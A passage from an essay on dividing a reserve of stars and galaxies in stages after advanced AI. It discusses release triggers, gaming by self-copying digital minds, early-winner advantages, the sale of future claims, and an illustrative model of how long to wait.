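If stars filled space evenly, the nth shell would hold 3n² − 3n + 1 times as many stars as the first, so the second would hold seven times as many and the third 19 times. The actual number grows more slowly because the galaxy is flat. The shells would pass the edge of the galaxy after about 80 rounds, and the next 2,000 or so rounds would release little except the Magellanic Clouds and some smaller companion galaxies, until the shells reached Andromeda.

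The reachable universe contains 16.5 million shells. Expansion removes the outermost one, with its roughly 3,600 galaxies, every thousand years. If people assigned one shell a century, they would finish after about 1.5 billion years and lose roughly a quarter of the galaxies before then. At one shell a year they would lose 0.3%, but they would have little time to learn between rounds.

It would be better to define rounds by how much they give out. If each round gave out as many stars as all the earlier rounds together, the total could grow from ten million stars to the whole reachable universe in about 50 rounds, or 5,000 years at one round per century.

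People can correct the rules between rounds, but owners keep what they have already received, so any compensation for an earlier mistake has to come out of what is left. Suppose people leave digital minds out of the early rounds and later decide that these minds deserve 80% of everything. If 20% has already gone to others, people can still correct the mistake by giving digital minds all the rest, but they can't if 30% has gone, because only 70% is left.

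Both schedules assume that a property title will still mean something when the next round comes, and an early round would test this. The sceptic in *On owning galaxies* denies it. If the sceptic is right, people would find out after giving away ten million stars instead of twenty billion galaxies.

### What should start each round

Founders could tie each release to a date, a distance, a discovery or a vote.

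Fixed dates are the hardest release condition to manipulate. Nobody has to certify that the date has arrived, and the holder cannot keep the reserve closed by putting off a decision to open it. But the date will arrive whether or not people have learned anything in the meantime, and rivals who know it decades ahead can spend that time preparing for it.

Dividing the reserve by distance determines which parts people release, but not when. Founders could set the timing by opening each shell of space once settlers had filled the one before it. But if Earth had to approve them, each release would have to wait for news to reach Earth and permission to return. Settlers would then take more than six million years to cross the Milky Way, instead of about 80,000 years at light speed. The rule would also let the fastest settlers control the timing.

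Discoveries work well as triggers when an instrument can settle the question. People could agree to wait until astronomers know whether dark energy is weakening, or until physicists know whether anyone could cause vacuum decay. Forethought thinks it may be desirable to wait until technology is close to its limits, but it would be harder to tell when that had happened. Someone would have to announce that the moment had come, and the Moon Agreement did not assign anyone to do this.

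No instrument can show that people now understand ethics, so founders could measure whether opinions about it have stopped changing. A large random panel might meet every 20 years and say what percentage of the universe should go to each purpose. If the answers changed by less than five percentage points three times in a row, further waiting would probably teach people little. But the answers might have stopped changing either because people had found the truth or because everybody had absorbed the same propaganda, and the panel couldn't tell which.

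Economic growth is another measurable trigger. Forethought might start limits on space claims once the space economy reached a certain size, and founders could also use a threshold to end them. For example, founders might open some of the reserve once collectors caught a tenth of the Sun's light. That would release stars when people began to need them, but a company could trigger an early release by building collectors.

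Of the triggers, only a vote can take account of things nobody foresaw, but it is also the easiest to capture. The sensible arrangement is probably a combination in which a date sets the earliest moment for each round, a council votes on whether to go ahead, and the treaty limits how much the council can release at once.

The founders also need to decide what happens if the reserve is not renewed. Expiry dates like those in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suit most institutions because people can manage if the institution ends. But if a reserve lapsed, the galaxies would go to whoever got there first. The treaty should therefore name a fallback, such as equal shares for everyone. Anyone who preferred the fallback to the reserve could then get it just by blocking renewal.

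### Copying oneself before the next round

If each tranche is divided equally among everyone on a register, and digital minds can register, people could claim more by copying themselves. On Bostrom's figures, a star could run about 10²⁵ human minds. One person's equal share of the Sun could run about a quadrillion copies of that person, more than 100,000 times as many people as are alive today. If only one person did this, they and their copies would get almost the entire next tranche. If everybody did it, they would all use their sunlight to run copies without increasing their share.

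The critic's rule of one claim per person, however many copies, would stop the crudest strategy, which is to copy oneself to gain more claims. People could still have descendants very quickly and shape them to be loyal, perhaps in secret. The critic replies, correctly, that forcing loyalty on one's offspring would violate their rights, but inspectors would have to distinguish forced loyalty from an ordinary strict upbringing.

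A stronger rule would take each newcomer's share out of their creator's share. Copying would then gain nothing, but anyone else born after the founding would also get nothing except by inheritance, and a reserve is partly meant for people whose parents own nothing. A compromise, in which a newcomer gets a fraction of a share from the common pool and the rest from their creator, doesn't help much. Copying is still profitable whenever that fraction is worth more than the cost of running one more mind, and with minds this cheap, almost any fraction above zero is enough to make it so.

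The register could also use a past date that nobody knew in advance. In 2140 the council would draw a year at random from the previous 50 and count everyone who was alive in that year. People could no longer make a trillion copies the week before a release and delete them afterwards. They would have to keep the copies running for decades, which would cost more but might still be worth it.

### When early winners enter later rounds

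The critic's later rounds might be contests, which tend to favour earlier winners. Suppose two rivals compete for ten equal tranches, and one starts with 60% of the first. Each rival's share of the next tranche is proportional to the square of what it holds so far, so a rival with twice as much wins four times as much. The leader gets 69% of the second tranche, 77% of the third and 96% of the tenth, and ends up with 84% of the total.

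If people divided the later tranches in proportion to holdings, as in an auction where everyone bids as much as their holdings allow, the leader would stay at 60%. If they split those tranches equally between the rivals, the leader's share would fall to 51%.

*Dos Capital*, an online essay on AI and inequality, sets out what would have to be true for people who invest wisely today to end up owning galaxies. Among other things, robots would have to replace all human labour, returns on capital would have to stay high, governments would have to redistribute little, and people would have to respect property of any size indefinitely. Dividing later tranches of the reserve equally among people would reduce inequality while still respecting property, because it would take nothing from anybody.

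The gap between rounds also gives leaders time to pull away. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100% a year. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times what it was at the start. The plan would confine such growth to special zones that both countries monitor. Without a rule like that, a leader would have enough time in the century between the first two tenths to make sure of winning the second.

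Distance makes it harder for early winners to dominate later rounds. Someone who wins Andromeda can't use its energy in a contest near the Sun for at least five million years, so later rounds would depend mostly on what people own close to home. This is another reason to give out distant galaxies early and nearby stars late. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that anyone could dominate permanently even inside the solar system, because it is hard to send power between planets and radiation constantly wears down equipment.

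According to the critic, the supplement acknowledges that if people expect to divide the future by bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion jockeying for position. Releasing the reserve in stages would restart the jockeying before each round unless the shares were fixed in advance. The scenario's epilogue also mentions a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The critic expects people to game this, which would be especially easy over several rounds because everybody would have seen what the previous judges rewarded.

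### Selling tomorrow's share today

The epilogue gives everyone tickets to a share of space, which they can sell. The supplement raises the possibility of a waiting period before they can sell, though its authors find even this somewhat paternalistic. One reader in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubts that many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

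A share of a later tranche would be much cheaper than a share of one that opens at once. If the share will be worth $50,000 when the tranche opens in a century, a lender who wants 5% a year would advance about $380 for it today. For a tranche a thousand years away, the lender would pay nothing. Most people won't live to see the later tranches unless medicine ends ageing, so many would probably take the $380. By 2140 a few lenders could hold most of the claims, and the council would be opening a reserve that they already owned in practice. The lenders would also have a strong reason to press for an early opening.

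Such loans are easier to ban for future tranches than for property that people already use. The treaty could assign claims to whoever is on the register when the tranche opens, so nobody would have anything to pledge beforehand. People might still sign private promises to hand over whatever they receive. Courts could refuse to enforce these promises. The nightwatchmen could too, but only if the founders provided for it in advance, since Forethought would have them enforce contracts between distant parties on request.

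### How long to wait

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It treats the reserve as a single block and asks when people should divide it.

Let V₀ be the value of dividing it today, on a scale where a perfect division is worth 1. Let G be the most that people could add to this by learning, and L the rate at which they learn. Let k be the share of the reserve's value that they lose each year on average, to expansion and to the risk of seizure together. If they wait T years, the value is

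e^(−kT) × [V₀ + G(1 − e^(−LT))]

The bracket grows as people learn, quickly at first and then more slowly. The factor in front of it shrinks for as long as they wait. The value is highest when another year's learning is worth exactly what another year's risk costs, which happens at

T = (1/L) × ln[G(L + k) / (k(V₀ + G))]

If the result is negative, they should divide the reserve at once. Suppose V₀ is 0.5, G is 0.4, and L is 0.01, so people learn half of what there is to learn in about 70 years.

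| Yearly loss | Best wait | Value then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 5.5 billion (expansion only) | 1,700 years | 0.90 |
| 0.01% | 380 years | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 160 years | 0.70 |
| 0.3% | 65 years | 0.57 |
| 0.5% | 29 years | 0.52 |
| 1% | None | 0.50 |

The 1,700 years in the first row is a limit, not a target, because people would have 99% of the gain after 460 years. At a loss of 0.1% a year, the exact date hardly matters between 100 and 300 years, since waiting 100 years gives 0.68 and waiting 300 gives 0.65. But waiting 1,000 years gives 0.33, which is much worse than dividing everything today.

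The value of waiting depends on how fast people learn relative to the yearly risk. If AI let people learn ten times as fast, they could tolerate ten times the yearly risk and get the same result by waiting a tenth as long. If people needed a thousand years to learn what they learn in a century in the model, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.1% a year.

### Whether the risk stays constant

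With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly loss is below 0.8%. Arms control agreements have failed at a higher rate than that. A post on Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One collapse in 30 years suggests a risk of about 3% a year. Losing an arms treaty is less serious than losing a galaxy, since the countries can negotiate another treaty, but agreements between rivals don't last for centuries by default. The post concludes that the American and Chinese governments should accomplish what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

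The same scenario has a supplement with a release date a thousand years away, probably because the team expects the risk to fall. In the scenario, people hand control of the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, to AI systems around 2040, once they are very certain the systems can be trusted.

The answer changes if the risk falls over time. Suppose the yearly risk of loss is 1% for the first 30 years and 0.01% afterwards. People who get through the 30 years should then wait until about year 380 to divide the reserve, although going by the table's last row, they would divide it immediately. Waiting is worth 0.64 on average, even counting the risk of losing everything early on, compared with 0.5 for dividing now. It remains better as long as the dangerous period lasts less than about 54 years.

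The risk could also rise. In *Plan A*, a post on further work, Larsen (2026) mentions Tom Davidson's criticism that the scenario creates "dry tinder". Companies keep building computers under the agreement but are barred from using them for the most dangerous research, so they could quickly switch them to that research if the agreement failed. A reserve would have the same problem, because the solar system's industry would keep growing while the stars stayed closed. A launch fleet that would take decades to build today might then take a month. If the risk started at 0.1% a year and doubled every 50 years, the best wait would drop from 160 years to about 70.

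A commenter on *AI 2040* would rather shrink chip factories than let them keep expanding slowly under a plan to halt AI progress entirely, so that anyone who left the deal would need as long as possible to catch up. The equivalent for a reserve would be to cap launchers and the collectors that power them, as well as banning launches.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a seized reserve is worth nothing. If it were worth 0.3, because whoever seized it would still do some good with it, the best wait would rise from 160 years to about 200 at a 0.1% risk, and from zero to about 29 years at a 1% risk. If whoever was likely to seize it would fill the galaxies with suffering, its value would be negative and people should wait less.

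It also assumes that people learn steadily and never get worse. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* worries that religious believers will tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that the practice will spread as people compete to show loyalty. Another expects dogmatic settlers to drift away from their original beliefs within a couple of thousand years, and probably within a few hundred. If the first is right, G could shrink towards zero while the reserve was still closed, and the risk would keep accumulating with nothing to offset it. The second participant suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. This rule would be worth adopting at the start because it protects the gains from waiting.

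The formula leaves out fairness to people born later. Someone who thinks those people have a right to a say would wait longer than the formula implies, even if waiting did not improve the eventual division.

The model also gives no reason to release the reserve in stages. If every galaxy is worth the same and faces the same risk, the best release date is the same for all of them, so staggering the releases is worse. Stages make sense when galaxies differ, for example because a thief would take the nearest stars first. They also make sense when nobody knows the risk. If the yearly chance of seizure is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, a reserve that survives for a century is about 73% likely to face the lower risk, so people should wait until then to set the next date.

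The best argument for releasing the reserve in stages is that a small release can teach people things they couldn't learn by thinking, such as whether owners respect one another's titles and whether caretakers hand over a star when told to. Suppose that giving out a few thousand nearby systems, a negligible share of the universe, doubled the rate of learning. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the best time to wait before releasing the rest would fall from 160 years to about 110, and the value would rise from 0.70 to 0.77. The systems would have to be close, because settlers at a star 20 light-years away could send back their first results about 40 years after they left, while the first news from Andromeda would take five million years.
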